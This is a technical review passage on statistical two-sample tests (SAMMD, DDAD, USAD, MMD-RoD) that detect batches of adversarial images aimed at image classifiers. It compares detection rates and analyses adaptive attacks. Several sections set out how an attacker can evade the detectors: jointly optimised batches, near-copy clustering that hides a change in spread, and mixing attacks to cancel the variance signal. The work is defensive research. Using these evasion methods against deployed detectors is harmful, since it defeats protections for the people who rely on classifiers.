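Zhou and colleagues later reran SAMMD with its default settings. The table shows how often it rejected batches of 50 adversarial images from CIFAR-10, by attack and perturbation budget.

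| Attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 16% | 55% | 99% | 100% |
| Basic iterative method | 15% | 25% | 79% | 98% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 15% | 14% | 48% | 95% |
| FGSM | 19% | 23% | 68% | 100% |
| PGD | 19% | 20% | 83% | 99% |

The detector is reliable at 8/255, the budget most common in this literature, but misses most batches at 1/255.

SAMMD also needs features that respond to the attack. Gao and colleagues made adversarial examples on a ResNet-34, took the features from a ResNet-18, and found that detection still worked well. Zhou and colleagues attacked networks less similar to the ResNet-18, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Using ResNet-18 features, SAMMD detected 99.5% of AutoAttack batches made against that same network, but only 39% of those made against a WideResNet-28 and 37% against a Swin Transformer. Zhou and colleagues also used smaller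 batches, which may explain part of the disagreement.

#### Features or bootstrap?

SAMMD changed the features, the tuning and the threshold. To separate their effects, Gao and colleagues applied the wild bootstrap to two other tests, one with a tuned Gaussian kernel on pixels and one with a deep kernel that learns its own features. SAMMD still detected more adversarial batches. Since all three tests used the bootstrap, this advantage must come from the kernel.

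Another test used semantic features with a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, and Gao and colleagues take its results as confirmation that the features matter. Measuring the bootstrap's contribution would require a version of SAMMD with an ordinary permutation threshold, and they describe none. That contribution is probably small, because the bootstrap's weights are almost independent at the chosen setting.

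### A detector joined to a denoiser

A defender who discards every rejected batch also discards the clean inputs in it. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *DDAD* that this is a serious loss where data are scarce, as with medical images of rare diseases. Their defence sends a rejected batch through a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the adversarial perturbation, and then classifies the result.

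The defence uses SAMMD's kernel and training objective, but it trains the kernel in advance on clean images and known adversarial examples, then keeps it fixed. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting estimate of the squared MMD "MMD-OPT". They next train the denoiser in four steps:

1. Make adversarial examples from a set of labelled clean images.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to them.
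3. Pass them through the denoiser.
4. Adjust the denoiser to reduce the sum of two terms, the MMD-OPT between the clean and the denoised images and 0.01 times the classifier's loss on the denoised images.

The MMD term makes the denoised images, as a group, resemble clean ones, and the loss term moves each image back towards its correct label.

In this training, the two samples are dependent because each denoised image comes from an image in the clean sample. This dependence need not bias the estimate. The MMD formula that Zhang and colleagues use leaves out the similarity between items in the same position, so if both lists are in the same order, no denoised image is compared with its own source. Shuffling one list would add some image-source pairs to the sum and lower the estimate slightly.

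#### One verdict for a mixed batch

When deployed, the defence accepts or rejects each batch as a whole. An accepted batch goes straight to the classifier, and a rejected batch goes through the denoiser first. If a batch contains both clean and adversarial images, rejecting it means the denoiser also alters the clean images, while accepting it lets the adversarial images reach the classifier unchanged.

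If ten of 50 images are adversarial and the detector has about 5% power, as Zhou and colleagues measured for SAMMD on such batches, the ten images would bypass the denoiser about 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier defences on both clean and attacked images, but the defence's overall accuracy depends on whether attackers fill batches with adversarial images or mix a few into clean batches.

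#### Dependence and the cost of false alarms

Zhang and colleagues define the MMD for two sets of IID observations. Fixing the kernel in advance removes one of the problems that near-copies cause for SAMMD, because no part of the incoming batch is used for training and near-copies cannot end up on both sides of a split. The test still needs a threshold that suits clustered batches.

A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that discards data. If the classifier is right on 95% of untouched clean images and 88% of denoised ones, a false-alarm rate of 5% lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.35 percentage points. A one-feature permutation test on clusters of four near-copies has a false-alarm rate of 20%, which lowers accuracy by 1.4 points.

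The theoretical motivation for the defence does not involve independence. Zhang and colleagues prove, for two classes, that the error rate on adversarial images is at most the error rate on clean images plus the $L^1$ distance between the two distributions. This distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. Half the distance would be enough for the bound, since the images that the classifier gets wrong form one such set.

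With a kernel whose absolute value never exceeds 1, the MMD is at most the $L^1$ distance but can be much smaller. A denoiser that achieves a small MMD therefore does not necessarily make this bound small.

### The two statistics in USAD

USAD, the detector of Zhou and colleagues, replaces the MMD with two other statistics, both computed from the classifier's semantic features. It sets its threshold with a permutation test, which is exact if clean inputs are IID.

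#### Variance discrepancy

The first statistic compares the spreads of the two samples, where $V_P = 1-\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')$ for a Gaussian kernel. The variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared difference:

$$\mathrm{VD}(P,Q)=(V_P-V_Q)^2$$

The estimate $\widehat V$ of a sample's spread is one minus the average similarity between its different items. With the toy kernel $2^{-|a-b|}$, the samples {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6} both have a spread of 0.583, so their VD is 0, but their squared MMD estimate is 0.663. The samples {0, 1, 2} and {−2, 1, 4} have the same centre but different spreads, 0.583 and 0.911. Their VD is 0.108, and their squared MMD estimate is −0.134.

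Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks can change the spread of the features without necessarily shifting the kernel mean. For a Gaussian kernel this cannot be literally true. The spread equals $1-\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2$, so two distributions with different spreads have kernel means of different lengths, and

$$|V_P-V_Q| = \big|\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_Q\rVert^2\big| \le 2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)$$

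Any difference that VD can detect is therefore also present in the MMD with the same kernel.

VD can still be much more powerful, because it tests for one particular kind of difference, while the MMD collects noise from every feature of the kernel. For example, if a test of a single feature would detect a shift in that feature 90% of the time, a test that gives equal weight to that feature and nine irrelevant ones would detect the same shift about 56% of the time.

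#### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

The second statistic measures how unstable the features are around each image. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to a boundary between classes, so a little random noise may change their features in unusual ways. The detector makes 200 copies of each image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each copy, and computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of the copies' features. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is the squared MMD between the matrices of the two samples:

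$$\mathrm{PCD}(P,Q)=\lVert\mu_{\Sigma_P}-\mu_{\Sigma_Q}\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_{\Sigma_P}$ is the kernel mean of the matrices for images from $P$. The kernel compares two matrices by their entries or by the entries of their matrix logarithms.

The 200 copies of each image do not create dependence within the batch. They all go into a single matrix for that image, and each image gets fresh noise, so independent images give independent matrices.

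#### Combining the two

USAD puts the estimates into a vector $T=(\widehat{\mathrm{VD}},\widehat{\mathrm{PCD}})$ and computes $T^\top\widehat\Sigma^{-1}T$, where $\widehat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the two estimates on clean data. The inverse rescales the estimates to comparable units and reduces double counting of the evidence they share.

For example, suppose both statistics have a standard deviation of 1 on clean data and a correlation of 0.5. The combined value is $4/0.75 \approx 5.3$ whether only VD is high, with $T=(2,0)$, or both are high, with $T=(2,2)$. Without the correlation, the values would be 4 and 8.

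### Detection with USAD

The next table shows detection rates by number of queries for PGD examples from CIFAR-10 at 4/255. MMD-DUAL is an MMD test that combines several kernels (two here) the way USAD combines its statistics.

| Detector | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.832 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
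| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gap between SAMMD and USAD at ten queries is very large. If SAMMD kept its default training set in these runs, the practical gap was even larger, because its kernel had already been trained on hundreds of examples of the attack, while USAD needs no training. But the results for MMD-DUAL suggest that SAMMD's weakness comes partly from its kernel rather than from the MMD itself.

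VD alone matches USAD in this table, but not in every setting. On a WideResNet-28, with 50 queries at 4/255, VD detected 32% of PGD batches and 48% of Carlini-Wagner batches. PCD detected more than 90% of each, and USAD about 95%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, VD detected 52% of FGSM batches against a ResNet-50, PCD 93% and USAD 97%. The two statistics therefore complement each other.

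#### Mixed batches

The order changes when the batch also includes clean images. These rejection rates are for 50 queries with PGD at 4/255. MMDAgg is another MMD test with several kernels.

| Clean share of the batch | SAMMD | MMDAgg | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 62% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 34% | 99% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
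| 60% | 20% | 55% | 14% | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 5% | 10% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| 100% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

With ten adversarial images among 50, VD alone detects more than twice as many batches as USAD. PCD has almost no signal here, so including it mostly adds noise. The combination is worth the lower detection rate if the defender does not know the attack, or if the attacker knows the detector.

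The effect of dilution on VD can be calculated. If a share $\pi$ of the batch is adversarial, the spread of the mixture differs from that of clean data by

$$V_{\mathrm{mix}}-V_P=\pi\,(V_Q-V_P)+\pi(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)$$

The last term arises because the images now surround two centres instead of one. For small $\pi$ the difference is roughly proportional to $\pi$, while the noise in the estimated spreads shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. If the adversarial share halves, keeping the same power takes about four times as many queries. The same rule holds for the MMD, since its squared value falls like $\pi^2$ and its noise on clean data like $1/m$. VD's advantage in mixed batches is therefore only a constant factor, and it too will miss an attack that is sparse enough. Zhou and colleagues agree that a very small adversarial share requires substantially larger batches.

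If an attack makes the features less spread out, the two terms in the formula have opposite signs and can cancel at a particular share of adversarial images. VD would then detect nothing, although both the adversarial images and the mixture differ from clean data.

#### Benign shifts

Like any test of $P=Q$, USAD may also reject clean batches whose distribution has shifted. Zhou and colleagues tested one such shift and found that VD and PCD values still clearly separated the shifted clean batches from the adversarial batches.

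That result is encouraging, but the permutation threshold does not use it. A shifted clean batch can be far from every adversarial batch and still cause an alarm. To tolerate the shift, an operator would need either a second threshold based on shifted clean batches or a new reference sample.

### What clusters do to the variance discrepancy

The effect of near-copies on VD follows from the formula for the MMD. Let a batch of $m$ images consist of clusters of $s$, and let $r$ again be the average centred similarity of two siblings as a fraction of the spread. Siblings raise the average similarity within the batch by $r\,V_Q\,(s-1)/(m-1)$. The estimated spread is one minus that average, so

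$$\mathbb{E}\,\widehat V(Y)=V_Q\left(1-r\,\frac{s-1}{m-1}\right)$$

The estimated spread falls by exactly as much as the squared MMD estimate rises. In the earlier example of two independent draws from {0, 1}, each submitted twice, the average similarity within the batch was 0.833. The expected spread estimate is therefore 0.167 instead of the true 0.25, which matches the formula's value of 0.25 × (1 − 1/3).

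With $r=0.9$, the estimate is 0.5% too low for 500 images in clusters of four and 7.3% too low for 50 images in clusters of five.

#### False alarms on clean clusters

Clusters also add noise. Let $g(a)=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,y)$ be the average similarity of an image $a$ to random images $y$ from $Q$, which is high for typical images and low for unusual ones. In a large batch, most of the error in $\widehat V(Y)$ comes from the average of this one number:

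$$\widehat V(Y)-V_Q\approx-2\,\big[\bar g_Y-\mathbb{E}\,g(y)\big],\qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\widehat V(Y)\approx\frac{4D\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}{m}$$

$D$ is the design effect for $g$. A permutation test on VD therefore behaves like a test on a single feature. If siblings in the standard clusters of four have a correlation of 0.9 in $g$, the VD test would reject 20% of clean batches, while an MMD test with ten equally weighted features would reject 65%. VD still needs a corrected threshold, but it is less sensitive to this correlation than the MMD because it does not add up the excess from many features.

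This advantage disappears if all images are about equally typical, because $\mathrm{Var}(g)$ is then close to zero and the result depends on the downward shift and the noise from pairs of images. PCD lacks this advantage because it is an MMD. If noise affects two shots of the same scene in similar ways, their covariance matrices are also near-copies, so the MMD's false-alarm calculations apply to PCD too.

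#### Attacks hidden by near-copies

In the batches Zhou and colleagues measured, adversarial images were more spread out than clean ones. Near-copies make a batch look less spread out, which counteracts this difference.

Suppose an attack raises the spread by 10%, and a test on VD detects it 90% of the time in a batch of 50 independent images. If the attacker instead sends five versions each of ten photographs, with a correlation of 0.9 between versions of the same photograph, the expected spread estimate is 1.1 × (1 − 0.073) = 1.019 times the clean value. Less than a fifth of the 10% increase remains. The extra noise still causes some rejections, and the detection rate is about 27%. This figure counts only the noise from single images and assumes that the reference sample has 50 independent images.

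The same near-copies would make this batch easier to detect with an MMD test whose threshold is set by permutation. A defender who expects clustered attacks could run both tests, each at half the significance level.

The attacker cannot push this much further, because if all 50 images come from one photograph, the spread estimate drops to about a tenth of its normal value and VD rejects. VD squares the difference, so it detects a spread that is too small as well as one that is too large.

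#### Video clips

In the UCF101 experiment, each batch is a 40-frame clip, so the items in it are strongly dependent. The absence of false alarms on clean clips seemed to suggest that both clips in a pair came from the same video, since a test that compares means would otherwise reject most pairs.

This inference holds for PCD, which compares kernel means, but not for VD. Frames from one video lie close together, which lowers the spread estimate for both clips. If the frames of both videos vary equally around their own averages, the actual difference in spread is close to zero. Shuffling mixes frames from the two videos, so the shuffled differences are larger than the actual one. For a single feature with a correlation of 0.9 between frames of the same video, a test on the difference in variance would reject only about 1% of clean pairs.

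If the true rejection rate is 1%, the chance of no rejections in 65 pairs is about 52%, so the experiment is compatible with clips from different videos if VD dominates the combined statistic. VD could still raise false alarms when one clip shows a still scene and the other a moving one, because their spreads differ.

### How the experimenters drew their batches

The dependence in a detector's test batches depends on how the experimenter samples them.

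| Experiment | Pool of adversarial examples | Test batch | Near-copies in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD, most attacks | one per correctly classified test image | 500 at random | none |
| SAMMD, repeated Square attack | four per test image | 500 at random | about ten pairs |
| USAD, CIFAR-10 | 10,000, one per test image | usually 50 at random | none |
| USAD, ImageNet | 500, from 500 images | 50 at random | none |
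| USAD, UCF101 | attacked videos | 40 frames of a clip | all frames |

Apart from the video clips, none of these batches resembles what a defender would receive from a black-box attack, which sends hundreds of successive queries about one photograph. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on USAD, no two items in a batch can share a source image. The high detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who makes one adversarial example from each of many unrelated photographs. This attacker is realistic (he might prepare his images on another network, for example), but his batches satisfy the IID assumption.

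Repeated draws from one pool also make the results look more precise than they are. Zhou and colleagues average over 1,000 repetitions, but on ImageNet all the batches come from the same 500 adversarial examples, and any two batches share five of them on average. The reported standard deviations measure variation between draws from that pool, not variation between sets of photographs or runs of the attack.

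Their results for SAMMD suggest that the remaining variation can be large. For PGD at 4/255 against a ResNet-18, with 50 queries, the detection rate is 83% in one table and 56% in another. Both tables describe the same settings, and the reported standard deviations are at most 2 percentage points, so sampling from a fixed pool cannot explain the gap. The cause may be a different set of adversarial examples, a different trained kernel or an unreported setting.

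An experimenter could compare clustered batches with nearly independent ones without running new attacks, by drawing whole clusters instead of single items from the repeated Square attack's pool. If the calculations above are right, clustering should raise the MMD estimate and lower the estimated spread.

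## Batches optimised jointly to evade the test

An attacker who knows the detector can try to fool the classifier and keep the whole batch close to clean data at the same time. In general terms, such an adaptive attack chooses the altered images $y_1,\dots,y_m$ together, each within the budget of its source image, to make

$$\sum_{i=1}^m L(f(y_i),c_i)\;-\;w\,T(X,\{y_1,\dots,y_m\})$$

as large as possible. $L$ is the classifier's loss, $T$ is the detector's statistic for the reference sample $X$ and the batch, and $w$ sets how much the attacker cares about evasion. The sum splits into one term per image, so without $T$ the attacker could treat each image separately. $T$ does not split.

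### Dependence without order or clusters

For the MMD, the part of the estimate that involves $y_i$ is

$$\frac{2}{m}\Big[\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac1n\sum_{j}k(y_i,x_j)\Big]$$

To lower the MMD, the attacker moves each batch image $y_i$ towards the reference sample and away from the rest of the batch, so the best position for each image depends on all the others. For example, with the kernel $2^{-|a-b|}$ and the reference sample {0, 1, 2}, if two batch items are at 0 and 1, the best of these three values for the third item is 2, but if the two are at 1 and 2, the best value is 0.

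The earlier corrections cannot account for this dependence. Every image can come from a different photograph, so there are no clusters to thin or to shuffle as a whole. The objective treats all images alike, so their order carries no information. In the extreme case, a feature's values in a batch of 50 always add up to the same total, and any two items have a correlation of −1/49. The batch mean then does not vary, but a wild bootstrap with centred weights would give it about 2% more variance than it would for independent items.

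Even a perfect estimate of this dependence would not help much, because the threshold has to be set for clean batches, which the attack does not affect. The attack only reduces the test's power, by making the statistic small.

### Adaptive attacks on SAMMD

Gao and colleagues used PGD to make two kinds of adaptive examples. For the first, they minimised only the kernel criterion, the estimated squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, and 89.08% of these examples still fooled the classifier. For the second, they also maximised the classifier's loss, and 61.34% fooled it, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack. Neither kind evaded SAMMD. They conclude that attacking the test also weakens the attack on the classifier.

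Surprisingly, the attack designed to fool the classifier as well as the test fooled the classifier less often than the attack aimed only at the test. Let $F$ be the kernel criterion and $L$ the total classifier loss, and suppose that batch $A$ minimises $F$ while batch $B$ minimises $F-L$. Then $F(B)-L(B)\le F(A)-L(A)$ and $F(A)\le F(B)$, so $L(B)\ge L(A)$. With perfect optimisation, the second attack would therefore reach at least as high a total loss as the first. It could still fool the classifier on fewer images if the loss were concentrated in a few of them, but more likely the optimisation stopped well short of the minimum of $F-L$. A stronger attack might have evaded the test better and also fooled the classifier more often.

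The attacks also targeted a fixed-kernel stand-in for the test. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker has no other choice, because SAMMD tunes its kernel on part of the incoming data, after the attack is complete. This tuning makes evasion harder, but it changes only three numbers, which an attacker could try to predict by running the same procedure on his own batch.

### Attacks on two-sample tests in general

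Xu and colleagues attacked the tests directly, without a classifier. They took two samples from different distributions, for example pictures of cats and of dogs, and altered one within a small budget so that the tests would no longer tell them apart. Their "ensemble attack" uses 50 steps of PGD to minimise a weighted sum of the criteria of six tests. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the trained kernels and the other sample, and optimises the same batch that the tests then receive.

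#### The bound on power

Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the power that remains under attack. For a batch of $m$ items, and leaving out a term for the limited training data, it reads

$$\text{power}\;\ge\;\Phi\Big[\sqrt m\,F^*-C_2L_2\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{d\,\log(\sqrt m/\delta)}-C_3\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}\Big]$$

$F^*$ is the largest ratio of squared MMD to standard deviation that any allowed kernel achieves on the unaltered distributions, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $L_2$ limits how fast the kernel changes with its inputs, and $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guaranteed power falls as the budget $\epsilon$ or the dimension $d$ grows. This alone does not prove that an attack succeeds, since the actual power can stay high while its lower bound falls.

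Some attacks within the budget can evade the test at every batch size, even though the bound implies that a large enough batch defeats them all, since its first term grows like $\sqrt m$ and its attack term only like $\sqrt{\log m}$. For example, suppose $Q$ consists of the same kind of photographs as $P$, but with every pixel brighter by 4/255. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can undo the brightening. The batch is then an IID sample from $P$, and the test rejects it 5% of the time, whatever its size.

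The problem already appears in an earlier step, where Xu and colleagues bound the change in the estimated squared MMD by a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor. Their assumption about the kernel directly gives a bound of $4L_2\epsilon\sqrt d$, which does not shrink as $m$ grows. A shrinking bound would be suitable if the perturbations were random and their effects averaged out, but an attacker chooses them so that their effects add up.

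#### The measured losses

The table gives rejection rates for an MMD test with a deep kernel, a combination that rejects if any of the six tests does, and the robust test MMD-RoD described below. Without an attack, the first two always rejected on all five datasets. Blob and HDGM are simulated data, and Higgs is particle-physics data.

| Data | Batch size | Deep kernel, attacked | Any of six tests, attacked | MMD-RoD, no attack | MMD-RoD, attacked |
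|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 100 | 13% | 85% | 100% | 19% |
| HDGM | 3,000 | 26% | 73% | 61% | 0% |
| Higgs | 5,000 | 3% | 42% | 53% | 23% |
| MNIST | 500 | 9% | 21% | 100% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 19% | 43% | 100% | 91% |

The combination is less robust than it looks. With six independent tests at level 0.05, at least one would reject a clean batch 26% of the time, so unless Xu and colleagues corrected for this, the 21% rejection rate on MNIST is no evidence of detection.

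Some single tests rejected attacked batches much less often than the 5% expected for clean ones. On MNIST, two tests built on a trained classifier rejected 0.3% and 0.5% of them, and on Higgs an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel rejected 0.2%. An attack that only turned $Q$ into $P$ would leave the rate at about 5%. The lower rates suggest that the attacked batches matched the reference sample more closely than random clean samples would.

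This extra closeness is easy for the attacker to achieve. For a feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, the means of two clean samples of 500 typically differ by about $0.06\,\sigma$. Once the batch follows roughly the right distribution, small adjustments can remove that difference, and a test on the feature's mean then never rejects.

A defender could also reject batches that are suspiciously close to the reference sample. If the ten items in a batch are exact copies of ten different reference items, only 1,024 of the 184,756 ways to split the pool (0.6%) give an MMD estimate as low as the actual one. An attacker who expects this check can aim for a typical estimate instead of the lowest possible one.

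A secret reference sample also removes the extra closeness, but it does not restore detection. If the attacker has matched the batch mean to the mean of a known sample, the difference between the batch mean and the mean of a fresh sample of the same size has variance $\sigma^2/n+\sigma^2/n$, the same as for a clean batch. The rejection rate therefore only returns to 5%. Xu and colleagues similarly found on MNIST that the attack still reduced power after they replaced the reference sample with a new one.

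Hiding the trained kernel helped more. When the attacker knew the form of each test but had to train his own copy, the deep-kernel test on MNIST rejected 56% of attacked batches, compared with 9% when he had the trained kernel. The Gaussian-kernel test, which has one parameter to tune, rejected only 15%. SAMMD also has few parameters for an attacker to predict, although it tunes them on the attacked data.

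#### A robust kernel

MMD-RoD is a deep-kernel test trained against the attack. Training alternates between altering one sample to lower the criterion and adjusting the kernel to raise it on the altered sample. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this preserved nearly all the test's power under attack. On HDGM and Higgs, power under attack was low, which Xu and colleagues suggest may be due to a shortage of training data. The training also reduced power without an attack on these two datasets, which they attribute to altered training samples that were too hard to learn from.

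Despite these good results, an attack aimed at MMD-RoD alone would probably reduce its power further, because the attack in this comparison targeted seven tests at once. Training MMD-RoD also requires samples from $Q$ in advance, so someone trying to detect adversarial images would have to collect examples of the attack before it happens.

### Adaptive attacks on USAD

Zhou and colleagues ran a separate adaptive version of PGD against each of their statistics, with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The last row is a prediction explained below.

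| Detector | 10 queries | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| VD | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.546 | 0.614 |
| USAD | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VD, predicted | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.52 | (0.614) |

With only ten queries, VD and USAD both had a power of 1.000 against ordinary PGD. The adaptive attack therefore removed most of VD's power but less than a fifth of USAD's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can easily suppress the change in spread that VD measures, but has more trouble fooling the classifier while hiding the local instability that PCD measures.

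They also conclude that adaptive attacks lower power in small batches, but that larger batches make up for it. A second experiment complicates this picture. In an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack, they optimised each example for 200 steps, compared with five for PGD. With 50 queries, USAD detected 44.8% of batches and PCD 41.5%. (A recent detector that examines images one at a time caught none of the images.)

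Small perturbations, as well as evasion, may contribute to the low rates. The average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 0.072. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives a length of 0.87, about twelve times as much. An ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack with equally small perturbations would show how much of the loss comes from the evasion term. Results for batches larger than 50 would test the claim about batch size directly.

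### Do larger batches defeat the attacker?

The answer depends on whether the attacker optimised the batch that the defender tests or a larger pool from which the experimenter drew that batch.

| Attack | Images optimised together | Batch tested | Classifier to fool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, PGD | not stated | random subsets of the pool | yes |
| Xu and colleagues, ensemble attack | the full tested batch | the same batch | no |
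| Zhou and colleagues, adaptive PGD | the whole dataset, according to the formula | random draws from the pool | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, adaptive Carlini-Wagner | not stated | 50 queries | yes |

As written, the formula of Zhou and colleagues subtracts a single statistic from the loss summed over the entire dataset. With 10,000 images, each image has little influence on VD. If the spreads differ by 0.1, moving one image changes VD by only about 0.00004 times the change in that image's average similarity to the others. The classifier's loss would then determine almost every step, and VD could hardly have dropped to 0.186. For PCD, every step would also involve two million noisy copies. Zhou and colleagues probably worked in minibatches or used a different weight, though they mention neither.

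Whether the attacker optimises the whole pool jointly or in minibatches makes little difference to the dependence within the tested batches. If he fixes a feature's mean exactly over a pool of $N$ images, the mean of $m$ images drawn at random without replacement has $(N-m)/(N-1)$ times the variance it would have if the images were independent. For 50 images from a pool of 10,000, that is 99.5%. If he instead optimises minibatches of 100, a random batch of 50 contains on average only about 12 pairs from the same minibatch, out of 1,225. In both cases the batch is nearly an IID sample from a new adversarial distribution.

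The results for VD fit this explanation. If VD behaves like a two-sided test on one feature, with samples of equal size and a fixed difference between the distributions, its power of 0.614 at 50 queries implies the other values in the last row of the earlier table, which are all within 0.03 of the measured ones. By the same calculation, VD would need about 105 queries to reach a power of 0.9.

The recovery with larger batches is thus ordinary consistency against a fixed distribution. It applies to an attacker who prepares a large stock of images without controlling which of them end up in the same window, but not to one who supplies a whole window and optimises exactly those images. Only Xu and colleagues clearly tested the second kind of attack. On MNIST, the power of their six combined tests rose as the batch grew from 100 to 500 but stayed far below its level without an attack, and on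 Higgs the deep-kernel test failed even with 5,000 items. However, their attacker had an easier task because he did not also have to fool a classifier.

#### How close the attacker can get

For an MMD test with a fixed kernel, the outcome in very large batches depends on $D^*$, the smallest MMD between $P$ and any distribution the attacker can produce by replacing each source image with one that is within the budget and fools the classifier. If $D^*=0$, the attacker can send independent images that the test cannot distinguish from clean ones at any batch size.

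If $D^*>0$, joint optimisation only delays detection. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's means under the two distributions, over all functions whose norm in the kernel's space is at most 1. By a minimax argument, a single such function $f^*$ has a mean under $P$ that is at least $D^*$ higher than its mean under every distribution within the attacker's reach. To raise the average of $f^*$ over an actual batch, the attacker can at most give each image the highest value of $f^*$ available to it. These $m$ highest values are independent, so their average differs from its expectation by only about $1/\sqrt m$. The advantage of optimising the images together shrinks at the same rate.

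Adaptive attacks can only give upper bounds on $D^*$, since a better attack might get closer. For a test that uses only semantic features, $D^*$ could be zero. If trucks and frogs are equally common, an attack could give every truck the features of a random frog and every frog those of a random truck. The overall feature distribution would match that of clean images, but the classifier would mislabel every truck and frog. It is unclear whether a small budget allows a complete exchange. SAMMD's kernel also compares pixels, so the test could still detect frog features on pictures of trucks.

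VD is easier to evade because the attacker only has to match one number. For example, the attacker could mix two attacks that change the spread in opposite directions, in proportions that restore the clean value, which would leave VD with no signal at any batch size.

#### The cost of larger batches

Larger query batches improve detection only slightly if the reference sample stays the same size. With ordinary PGD at 8/255, 2% adversarial images and 100 reference images, USAD's rejection rate rose only from 5% with 50 queries to 11% with 1,000. The variance of a difference of means is proportional to $1/n+1/m$, which falls from 0.030 to 0.011 here and cannot fall below 0.010 with 100 reference images.

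Enlarging both samples makes the test more sensitive to harmless differences too. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean images in the same ten classes, VD falsely flagged 9.75% of 50-image batches using 100 reference images. If this rate reflects a fixed difference in one feature, making both samples ten times as large would raise the false-alarm rate to about 52%.
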